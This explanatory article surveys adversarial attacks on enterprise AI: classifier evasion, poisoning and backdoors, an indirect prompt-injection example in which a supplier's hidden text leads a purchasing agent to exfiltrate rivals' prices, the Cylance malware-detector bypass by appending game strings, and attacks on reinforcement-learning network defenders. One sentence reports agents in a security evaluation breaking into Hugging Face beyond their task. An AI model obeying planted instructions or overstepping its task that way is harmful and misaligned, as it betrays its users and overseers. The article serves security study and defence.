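# Adversarial machine learning attacks on autonomous agents in enterprise systems

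## Attacks on classifiers and attacks on agents: the basic concepts

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. The field developed around classifiers, models that map one input to one label or score, such as "malware" or "harmless". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first such attacks on spam filters to 2004. By 2013 researchers had found that neural networks that recognise images were vulnerable too.

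Companies now also run agents. An agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action and seeing the result. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. These agents read mail, triage software bugs, diagnose outages and change records, and they need permissions to do so. An outsider who controls something the agent reads may be able to use those permissions. The danger is greatest in the systems a company cannot run without: mail and shared files, the pipelines that build its software, cloud operations, security monitoring, the identity systems that control who may log in, and business records such as contracts and payments.

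Attacks on agents differ from criminals' use of agents to break into networks, which *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys as a separate line of research. They also differ from cases where an agent exceeds its task without anyone prompting it to. According to the evaluation group METR, this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

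The running example is a company whose purchasing department receives an offer from a dishonest supplier. A classifier scores the offer for signs of fraud. An autonomous purchasing agent then reads it, compares it with existing terms and drafts a reply. For this work, the agent can also open the archive of the company's contracts with every other supplier. The dishonest supplier has no account on the company's systems and can only write the offer.

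### Adversarial examples

The fraud classifier turns each offer into a list of numbers $x$ (unit price, delivery time, how often certain words occur) and maps the list to a label $f(x)$. Let $y$ be the correct label. An adversarial example is an altered input $x+\delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. This budget caps the change to any single feature under the maximum norm, and the length of the whole change under the Euclidean norm. An attacker can also drop the budget and look for the smallest change that flips the label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an early attack on image classifiers that works this way.

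In a linear classifier it is easy to see why a small change can be enough. The score is a weighted sum, $s=w\cdot x$, and a positive score means "fraud". Suppose there are 100 features, with weights of average size 0.4. The supplier shifts every feature by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The shifts add up:

$$\Delta s=-\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{100}|w_i|=-0.05\times 100\times 0.4=-2.0 .$$

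An offer that scored +1.0 now scores −1.0. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, its estimated probability of fraud drops from 73% to 27%, although no feature has moved by more than 0.05. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight were exactly 0.4 in size, they would typically move the score by about 0.2, a tenth as far. The harm grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features, an adversarial step of the same size moves the score by 200. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) includes a similar toy example with a larger step of 0.5 per pixel, which raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%.

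In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in a largely linear way, despite their many layers. They used this idea to design a fast attack. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each input feature, and takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error.

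The attack works, but the explanation for it is less well supported. It assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in one region where the network is linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above is exact for linear models and shows how small changes can accumulate, but researchers still disagree about why deep networks are so fragile.

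The budget $\varepsilon$ suits photographs, where people cannot see a small enough change, but it suits business documents poorly. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an altered input in a security setting has to follow the rules of its format, so many numerically valid changes correspond to no real file. But the supplier does not have to keep its changes small. It can add ten pages of bland prose to the offer, and researchers have evaded a commercial malware detector in much the same way.

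### How NIST sorts the attacks

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. It lists three goals for attacks on any machine-learning system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker prefers, an availability breakdown keeps other people from using it, and a privacy compromise reveals restricted information. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output.

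Evasion and poisoning are methods for reaching these goals. Evasion changes the inputs to a finished model and leaves the model itself alone. Poisoning plants material in what a system learns from, stores or loads. (NIST's own glossary confines the word to training, but Vassilev and colleagues also write of "knowledge base poisoning", where the planted document sits in a store that the model searches while in use. With agents the wider sense is the useful one.)

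| Kind of attack | What the attacker needs | Usual goal | In the purchasing department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of an input | Integrity | The supplier rewrites a fraudulent offer until the classifier passes it |
| Poisoning | Control of training data, the model, or stored and loaded material | Integrity or availability | Planted old offers teach the classifier to pass anything that contains a certain phrase |
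| Privacy attack | Often only the ability to send queries | Privacy | A rival works out from the scores whether its past offers were in the training data |
| Misuse | The ability to send queries | Misuse | An employee talks the company's language model into drafting a forged invoice |

The phrase in the poisoning row is a trigger, and the planted behaviour that appears only with the trigger is a backdoor. Among attacks on classifiers, only this one requires someone both to plant training examples and to submit an input containing the trigger later. Model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's parameters or a working equivalent from its outputs to queries, counts as a privacy attack and is often used to prepare a different attack.

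Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to its internal parameters, and a black-box attacker has none. Others fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. NIST defends white-box attacks, which can look unrealistic, mainly as a worst-case test. They belong in the same group as adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence in use.

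Our supplier has only black-box access, which is less of a handicap than it sounds. Recent methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries in typical cases, and an attacker who cannot send queries can build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Transfer matters for language models too, because anyone can download an open-weight model, develop an attack with full access to it, and then try that attack on a closed commercial model.

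### The agent loop

Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent to compare the new offer with the current contract for the same part and to send the supplier a reply. A language-model agent goes about it like this:

1. The agent's software assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model is given when it chooses its next action. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the buyer's request, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far.
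2. The model produces text. This may be a final answer, or it may be a tool call, a request to run a function such as opening a file or sending mail.
3. The software runs the function with the agent's own permissions.
4. The software adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps.

On an honest day the agent opens the offer, opens one contract, drafts a reply, sends it and stops.

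In symbols, let $g$ be the buyer's request, $o_t$ what the agent observes at step $t$, and $a_t$ the action it takes. The history at step $t$ is $h_t=(g,o_1,a_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$. The agent is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the light of the history:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid h_t).$$

The attacker controls some of the observations. The supplier writes the offer; it does not write the buyer's request or the contracts. Within the observations it controls, it wants to choose the content that maximises

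$$\Pr\big[\,a_t\in H(h_t)\ \text{for some } t\le T\,\big],$$

where $T$ is the last step and $H(h_t)$ is the set of actions that would be harmful after that history. The set has to depend on the history. Sending mail to the supplier is the agent's job, until the mail contains a competitor's prices.

This definition differs from the one for classifiers in three ways. It has no single correct label $y$, because a good agent could do the task in many ways. It has no budget $\varepsilon$, because the supplier can write whatever it likes as long as nobody at the company notices. It also adds the phrase "for some $t$", because the attacker of an agent can profit from a bad action at any point in a long run, whereas the attacker of a classifier needs one particular output to be wrong. If each step independently had a 2% chance of a harmful action, a run of 30 steps would have a 45% chance of at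 least one.

Real steps are not independent, because a planted sentence stays in the history and affects every later choice. Xu and colleagues argue that persistent context and repeated tool use can thus turn small compromises into failures of the whole run. But a long chain of steps can also work against the attacker. To leak a contract, the agent must open the archive, pick the right file, put its contents in a message and send it. If each of those four actions succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 41% of the time, and the supplier usually cannot watch what goes wrong and correct it. Neither calculation replaces measuring success rates on real agents.

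### Prompt injection

NIST's list of attacker capabilities for generative models includes "resource control", which is not on its list for classifiers. Resource control is the ability to alter a document, web page or other source that the model will read while in use. The supplier has only this capability.

Prompt injection takes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an agent reads while doing someone else's task, and the user is often the victim. For example, a dishonest supplier might add a paragraph to its offer, perhaps in white type on a white page, telling any AI system that processes the document to report the prices the company pays the supplier's rivals. If the attack works, the agent opens the company's archive, copies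 the prices into its reply and sends it. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration. The supplier does this without stealing a password or altering the model, and the agent has permission for every tool call it makes.

Attackers can use the same route for other goals. Vassilev and colleagues list injected instructions that make a model give a false summary, hide a source, waste time on a pointless task or stop using one of its tools.

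All of this is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He accepts that the two look alike but warns that the likeness misleads people about the fix. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but in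 his view the underlying technology still has no distinction between data and instructions. He concludes that a complete fix may never come. This is an engineer's judgement, not a proof, but nobody has the equivalent of a parameterised query for a model that must read the offer in order to compare it.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison to the confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that acts for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The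 operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

Hardy points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became dangerous when the company gave the compiler extra rights for an unrelated purpose. From then on the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who could not write to the billing file would have had no such token to pass to the compiler.

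The purchasing agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the right to open the archive for the buyer's purposes, and the supplier's paragraph gets it to use that right for the supplier's purposes. One difference favours the attacker. Programmers could remove the definite cause of the compiler's confusion, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to limit what a confused one can do. He passes on a rule: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under that rule, the purchasing agent would lose access to the contract archive as soon as it opened the supplier's offer, and could no longer look up the contract that the buyer wanted compared.

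## A malware detector fooled by harmless text

An antivirus classifier has almost none of the purchasing agent's permissions. It reads a file and returns a verdict, and other software blocks the file or lets it run. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, showed how to get most malicious programs past the classifier in the antivirus product CylancePROTECT. They added text copied from a video game to the end of each file.

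Neither man claimed to be an AI expert. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the work took about a week, including the blog post (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). They chose Cylance because it was easy to download, was well respected and relied more heavily on machine learning than its rivals.

### How Cylance scored a file

Skylight Cyber's researchers describe their attack in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). They first switched on the product's detailed logging, which recorded a score for each file. They then tested known good and bad files and worked out that the scale ran from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Their main test file, a copy of the hacking tool Mimikatz with a single byte changed, scored −852.

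Cylance shipped its model to every customer inside the product. It had encrypted the model and obfuscated the code, but the researchers got around both by writing a small program that loaded Cylance's own scoring code and passed it the model file. On a scale of −1 to 1, the program scored Mimikatz at −0.852764, the same as in the log. The researchers could now score any file as often as they liked and watch the calculation as it ran, which is white-box access in NIST's terms.

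The calculation went like this:

1. A parser measured properties of the file, such as the number and names of its sections and whether its checksum was correct.
2. The engine compared each property with known values. Each comparison raised or lowered entries in a list of 7,000 numbers, the feature vector $x$. For the file's timestamp alone there were 3,523 date ranges to check.
3. Three matrices turned the feature vector into a score.

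With $\phi$ for the function applied after each multiplication (a tanh or a sigmoid, which squashes large values), the third step was roughly

$$s=\phi\big(C\,\phi(B\,\phi(Ax))\big),$$

where $A$ reduced 7,000 features to 256, $B$ turned those into another 256, and $C$ produced a single number.

Cylance had also added a list of exceptions covering a few dozen families of known programs. If a file was similar enough to one of these families, it got that family's verdict regardless of the main model's result. Ashkenazy and Zini guessed that Cylance had added the list in a hurry to cover up the main model's mistakes.

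### Sixty kilobytes from a game

The researchers' first idea was to make malware resemble a program on the exceptions list. They quickly gave this up because the comparison used thousands of features, and some were very hard to change. Their second idea was to look for a few features that were easy to change and had a large effect on the score.

The detector's engine computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of every string, or run of readable text, in a program file and looked it up in a large table. Each match changed the feature vector. Anyone can add a string to a program, whereas removing a section takes work specific to that program.

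The table held only the fingerprints, so the researchers did not know which strings to add. One entry in the exceptions list contained the name of an online game, which they later identified as Rocket League. They reasoned that Cylance might have retrained the main model after making the exception, and that the model might have learned to treat the game's text as a sign that a file was safe. They bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from it and appended them to Mimikatz. The score went from −852 to +999. They then kept only the strings whose fingerprints appeared in Cylance's table, which cut the addition to 60 KB, and the smaller addition still worked.

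Mimikatz still worked because Windows ignored the added text when loading the program. An executable file begins with headers and a table that lists where the file's sections of code and data are. The loader ignores any bytes after the last section, which are called the overlay (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026, *EXE-Bench*). Cylance's parser did read the overlay, so the classifier used the game's text as evidence even though the text had no effect on what the program did.

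The trick worked on all ten programs in the Center for Internet Security's list of the most common malware of May 2019. Skylight Cyber then appended the text several times to each file in a larger set of 384 malicious files, and the detector marked 340 of them (88.54%) as harmless. The method failed on the other 44, which is a lot for what Skylight Cyber called a "universal bypass". SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a figure of "over 83%", possibly from an earlier run with one copy of the text. Cylance's own tests gave 50%, which would still let half of an attacker's programs through.

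MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, explains the case differently. According to its record, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, the researchers got past the detector by using a second model they had found that overrode the first. Their own account does not support this. They considered using the override but dropped the idea. The strings changed the main model's score, and the researchers used the exceptions list only to choose which game to buy.

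### Cylance's fix

Ashkenazy and Zini did not warn Cylance because they considered this a "passive bypass" rather than a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019) called that irresponsible in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Ashkenazy and Zini's reasoning is at least understandable, since the classifier was applying what it had learned and there was no ordinary coding error to correct.

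Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, replied within three days. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. But Skylight Cyber had also run altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and no other component had stopped them. Cylance added tampering checks to the parser, strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

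BlackBerry Cylance asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to test its fix by trying the same technique and some additional ones on the new version. According to the company's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the product caught every altered file. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but that it had been unable to check the business edition, which SE Labs had tested.

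In the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder expected the patch to stop these particular strings and make similar attacks take more effort, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". They inferred this from successful attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and said they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes tampering harder.

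### A limit on function

The textbook attacker has to keep the change to an input below a budget $\varepsilon$. Skylight Cyber added five megabytes in its first attempt and nobody would have noticed, because nobody reads the raw bytes of a program. What limits the malware writer is that the altered file must still run and do its damage. If $B(x)$ stands for what program $x$ does when it runs, the attacker wants a file $x'$ for which

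$$f(x')=\text{harmless}\quad\text{and}\quad B(x')=B(x).$$

The attacker can change the file by any amount, as long as the program still behaves the same way. For example, the attacker can add bytes at the end, insert a new section or fill the gaps between existing ones.

This causes trouble for detectors that come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can flip the verdict. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that most methods with such guarantees assume small changes, while the real constraint on malware is the narrow set of transformations available. The paper instead uses monotone detectors, in which increasing a feature's value can make a file look more suspicious but never less. If the features count things an attacker can add, adding harmless text doesn't help the attacker. The drawback is that the detector can no longer count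 the presence of such things in a file's favour, as Cylance had wanted its detector to do for the game.

Appending bytes to malware carries little risk of breaking it, but fooling a detector that watches a program's behaviour requires altering the code itself, which can break the program. An evasion rate that counts broken programs as successes is too high. *Tarallo* (2025) ran original and altered malware five times each in an isolated environment and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining differences may have been chance variation between runs.

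### One wrong verdict

All this work got the attacker only one wrong verdict per file, but the attack was easy to repeat because the same 60 KB of text worked on many programs. The attacker still had to deliver the file, get it to run on the victim's computer, and have it steal or destroy something before anyone intervened. The CERT Coordination Center advised companies to add more checks along that route, in the mail server, the web proxy and the network's intrusion detection.

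The antivirus product also took no action for the attacker. The harm would have come from the attacker's own program, running with whatever rights it could get, whereas the dishonest supplier needs no program. A wrong verdict matters more when the classifier guards an agent, as in the later EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

In the same year as Skylight Cyber's finding, William Fleshman won a malware-evasion contest at the DEF CON hacker conference with a 100% success rate by appending or inserting plain text, according to CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack*. A buyer today would need to know how much detectors have changed since then.

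The best comparison of research detectors is the *EXE-Bench* study of July 2026. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same data and attacked them with altered copies of 5,000 programs. The attacks rewrote part of a header or injected content, sometimes megabytes taken from harmless software. *EXE-Bench* scores each detector on robustness and accuracy, with 1 as a perfect score for both. Robustness is the share of altered malware that the detector still catches, averaged over increasing sizes of change. Accuracy combines missed malware and false alarms on ordinary files.

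| Detector | What it looks at | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | About 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn with voting | The same bytes in fixed-size chunks, by majority vote | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | Up to 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | The file drawn as a grey image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

MalConv and EMBER GBDT are equally accurate on ordinary files, so a buyer who compared only that accuracy could not tell them apart. BBDnn's second place is less impressive than it looks, because it reads so little of the file that it misses much of the injected content. An attacker who knew this would put the content in the part BBDnn reads. The voting version has a formal guarantee but did worse than the plain one, probably because chunks full of harmless code outvoted the rest.

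The winner and Cylance's model both use features chosen by experts, so choosing features by hand does not explain the result. The way each handles strings may help to explain it. The EMBER features summarise a file's strings statistically, while Cylance's model looked up individual strings in a table, which gave an attacker specific strings to target.

Ashkenazy and Zini recommended combining machine learning with older methods. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues tested such a combination in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). Their system first compares a file with 236 signatures (byte patterns from known malware), then applies a model to its static features, and finally runs doubtful files in an emulator and classifies their behaviour. In the most cautious version, the signatures alone stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them, but about 25% when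 the attacker had a copy and avoided the patterns. Attackers may be able to get a copy because vendors often store signatures on the customer's machine, which is where Skylight Cyber found Cylance's model.

The cautious version is also slow, averaging four seconds or more per file, because every harmless program must go through the emulator. Faster versions let the static model clear any file it rates as very likely harmless. Cleared files never reach the behavioural check, so an attacker only has to fool the static model. One of the fastest versions still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its third stage stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two.

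Commercial products seem to do better than most research models, though the evidence is thinner. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted altered malware well, but certain other products on the scanning service VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. In *PhantomCall* (2026), researchers altered the internal call structure of malware and tested 5,029 of the resulting files on three commercial engines. Between 14% and 18% evaded detection.

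Those files had been tuned on research models and then simply tried on the commercial engines, whereas Ashkenazy and Zini spent their week studying the product they were attacking. The 14–18% is therefore better read as a minimum. An attacker with a copy of the product can also scan a batch of altered files beforehand and send only one that passes.

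## A network-defence agent given false observations

The Cylance classifier gave each file one verdict, and a mistake about one file did not change the next file. An agent that defends a network has a harder job because each action changes the network it must defend next. Researchers usually build such agents with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the result. Nobody tells it which action was correct. Over many practice runs it learns a policy that makes the total reward as large as possible:

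$$R_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Many methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$.

By 2017 researchers had shown that the gradient attacks used on image classifiers also worked on agents trained this way, mostly ones that played console games. Attacks on agents that defend networks followed a year later.

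### One critical server

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) built an emulated network of 32 nodes and 48 links. In a software-defined network, one central controller manages all the switches, so an agent can monitor and control the network from one place. An intruder already controlled three nodes and was moving towards a single critical server.

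The agent saw the network as 80 binary values, one for each node (compromised or clean) and one for each link (on or off). It had 68 possible actions. It could isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, place the critical server in one of three locations, or do nothing. The reward fell if the server was lost, if nodes were compromised or cut off from the server, or if the agent moved the server or chose an invalid action.

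Han and colleagues trained one agent with DDQN, an algorithm that learns $Q$, and another with A3C, which learns a policy directly. Both agents saved the server by isolating four nodes. The DDQN agent kept 21 nodes clean and connected to the server, and the A3C agent kept 20.

The researchers assumed that the agent would keep learning during use, so an attacker who could alter its readings or rewards could poison its training. They first flipped the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing those where the flip most increased the agent's error. This slowed the agent's learning, sometimes by a lot, but it still learned the best actions.

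False readings did far more damage. At each step, the attacker tried every node, then made one compromised node look clean and one clean node look compromised, choosing the two changes that made the agent's preferred next action look worst. The average number of nodes saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent.

That attack assumes a powerful attacker, who can read the agent's model and falsify any node. When the researchers limited the attacker to falsifying two nodes in each direction, the agents did better but still saved fewer than half as many nodes as without an attack. An attacker who had to use a substitute model did almost as well as one with access to the real model. Falsifying observations in only the first three steps of each training run also worked.

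The sequel, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), used a network of 100 nodes, again with one critical server. The attacker could see only about a third or a half of the network. Without an attack, the best policy saved the server and 92 nodes in one version of the network and 82 in the other. Under the strongest attack, with four false readings per step in the second version, the intruder took the server in almost every experiment.

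A defence called inversion cut that to under 30% on average. It assumes that an attacker has flipped readings to make the best action look bad, and searches for the readings that would make that action look best if flipped back. The search slows training considerably. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

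Both studies assume that the attacker can change what the detection system reports. Hiding a compromise this way is plausible, since an intruder who controls a machine can often make it report normal activity. Making a clean machine look compromised requires something more, such as traffic that sets off its alarms.

### A backdoor in the defender

An agent that loses the server in almost every run would probably never get past testing. A backdoor is harder to notice because the agent works normally until the trigger appears. Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning inserted very large rewards for the attacker's chosen action, which a simple check on the range of rewards would catch.

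Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show why it is not enough for an attacker to add modest rewards. Suppose one action ends the run at once, and another leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the second action is worth $0.99/(1-0.99)=99$. An attacker who can add a reward of at most 1 cannot make the first action look better.

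Their attack edits the training record instead. It finds steps where the agent did well, inserts the trigger into the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the attacker's choice. The agent then learns that this action earns a high reward whenever the trigger is present. The test environments ranged from Atari games to network defence, and in several of them the attack succeeded 100% of the time with little effect on ordinary performance. But the attacker needs write access to the training data, which is much more access than raising a false alarm requires.

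### Acting on a false state

An attacker can also leave training alone and deceive a finished policy. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe this case as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker has a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s_t$ with a false one, chosen from a set $B(s_t)$ of states it is able to fake. Then

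$$a_t\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t).$$

The false state appears only in the first expression. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state and the reward depend on the true state. The attacker chooses $\nu$ to minimise the total reward.

In a small example, a company's contract archive runs on machine A, and an intruder controls two laptops linked to A. The agent can isolate only one machine per step, so it cannot block both laptops and has to move the archive. It loses 1 point for moving the archive to nearby machine B, 3 for moving it to distant machine C, 5 for each step in which staff cannot use the archive, and 100 for losing the contracts. The intruder already controls B but cannot reach C. At step 1, it falsifies one reading so that B looks clean.

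| Step | True state of A, B, C | The agent's reading | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean, compromised, clean | clean, clean, clean | Move the archive to B | −101 |
| 2 | compromised, compromised, clean | the same as the true state | Isolate B | −5 |
| 3 | compromised, compromised, clean | the same as the true state | Restore the archive on C | −3 |

The total is −109. With a correct first reading, the agent would have moved the archive straight to C for a total of −3. Eight of the nine readings were correct, and the agent responded sensibly to all of them, but by step 2 the intruder had copied the contracts.

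The policy chose correctly for the state it was shown, in which moving to B was worth −1 and moving to C was worth −3. In the true state, the values were −109 and −3. A policy that allowed for false readings could give up 2 points by choosing C to avoid the risk of a much larger loss. If a "clean" report about B is false with probability $p$, moving there is worth $-1-108p$ on average, so C is the better choice once $p$ exceeds about 2%. However, the more cautious agent would also give up those points on the many days when nobody is attacking.

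Training an agent to show such caution is difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which helps protect classifiers by adding attacked inputs to their training data, was ineffective for many reinforcement-learning tasks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of false observations build up over a run. If the attacks used in training are too strong, the task becomes impossible and the agent learns nothing, but if they are too weak, the agent does not become robust.

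Zhang and colleagues instead penalised policies whose choices changed when the observation changed slightly. This made their agents considerably more robust to strong white-box attacks. The penalty suits a robot's sensors better than a security console, where one alert changing from "clean" to "compromised" should often change the agent's action.

### Adversarial policies and KataGo

An attacker who cannot alter the agent's observations can still act in the same environment, as another player or as an intruder on the same network, and create situations where the agent chooses badly. A strategy trained to do this is called an adversarial policy. The agent's observations remain accurate, and the attacker takes only actions the environment allows.

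The best-known victim is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that beat it in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. The adversaries won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo's play rather than by playing Go well. In the main attack, they let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounded it, and KataGo did not defend the stones until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never played.

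*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. The defences were training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but one new adversary needed only a slight variant of its old strategy and 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Go should be one of the easier places to fix this weakness, because the programs are much stronger than people on average and learn by playing against an opponent, so training for strength does not obviously conflict with training for robustness.

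The adversaries had a large advantage because they could practise without limit against a fixed copy of KataGo, which anyone can download. To practise in the same way, an intruder would first have to obtain a company's defence agent or build a good imitation of it.

### Attacks on simulated enterprise defenders

Most recent work on network-defence agents uses the CAGE challenges, a series of simulated networks with a defender and a scripted attacker. The second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 hosts in three subnets, and the attacker must move from staff machines through the enterprise servers to an operational target. The defender sees four bits per host, 52 in all, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

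Defenders can become very specialised in the attacker they trained against. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made minor changes to the two scripted attackers in the CAGE 2 contest. These changes worsened the score of one of the contest's two best defenders by up to 1,982%. The paper proposes a defender that represents the network as a graph, so that it can generalise to networks it has not seen.

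That graph-based defender was among the targets of Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*. They trained a separate attacker against each of five defenders, four in CAGE 4 and one in another simulator, CyberWheel. A small language model read a summary of earlier attacks and wrote a strategy, and a second model turned the strategy into code. The simulator ran the code against the defender, and the result served as the reward for training the first model. The attacker could use only the actions and observations that the simulator gives any intruder. Higher scores are better for the defender:

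| Defender | Scripted attacker | Attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL with expert rules (CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL with a learned coordinator (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL (CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

Trident made the CAGE 4 scores 628% worse on average. In CyberWheel, where the defender earns rewards by luring the attacker to decoys, Trident learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures. The simpler trained attacker did slightly better than Trident in CyberWheel, but in CAGE 4 it was much weaker and once did less harm than the script.

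The evidence here is weaker than in the KataGo case, although the two look similar. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote an attacker by hand in Trident's format, with no training and no language model. It gained full control of machines faster, returned to those it held and spent most of its time there on damage. Against H-MARL with expert rules, it brought the score to −843, almost exactly Trident's result. The score of KEEP, a graph-network defender, fell from −187 to −1,116.

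Much of the damage may therefore come from an attacker that pursues whatever loses the defender the most points. Even a perfect defender would lose more points to such an attacker, and the percentages do not separate this effect from flaws in what the defender learned. They do show that a good score against the standard script is weak evidence of how a defender will perform against other attackers. Rice and colleagues also found that two runs of an identical defender can differ by up to 14.9 points, which is too little to explain losses of several hundred.

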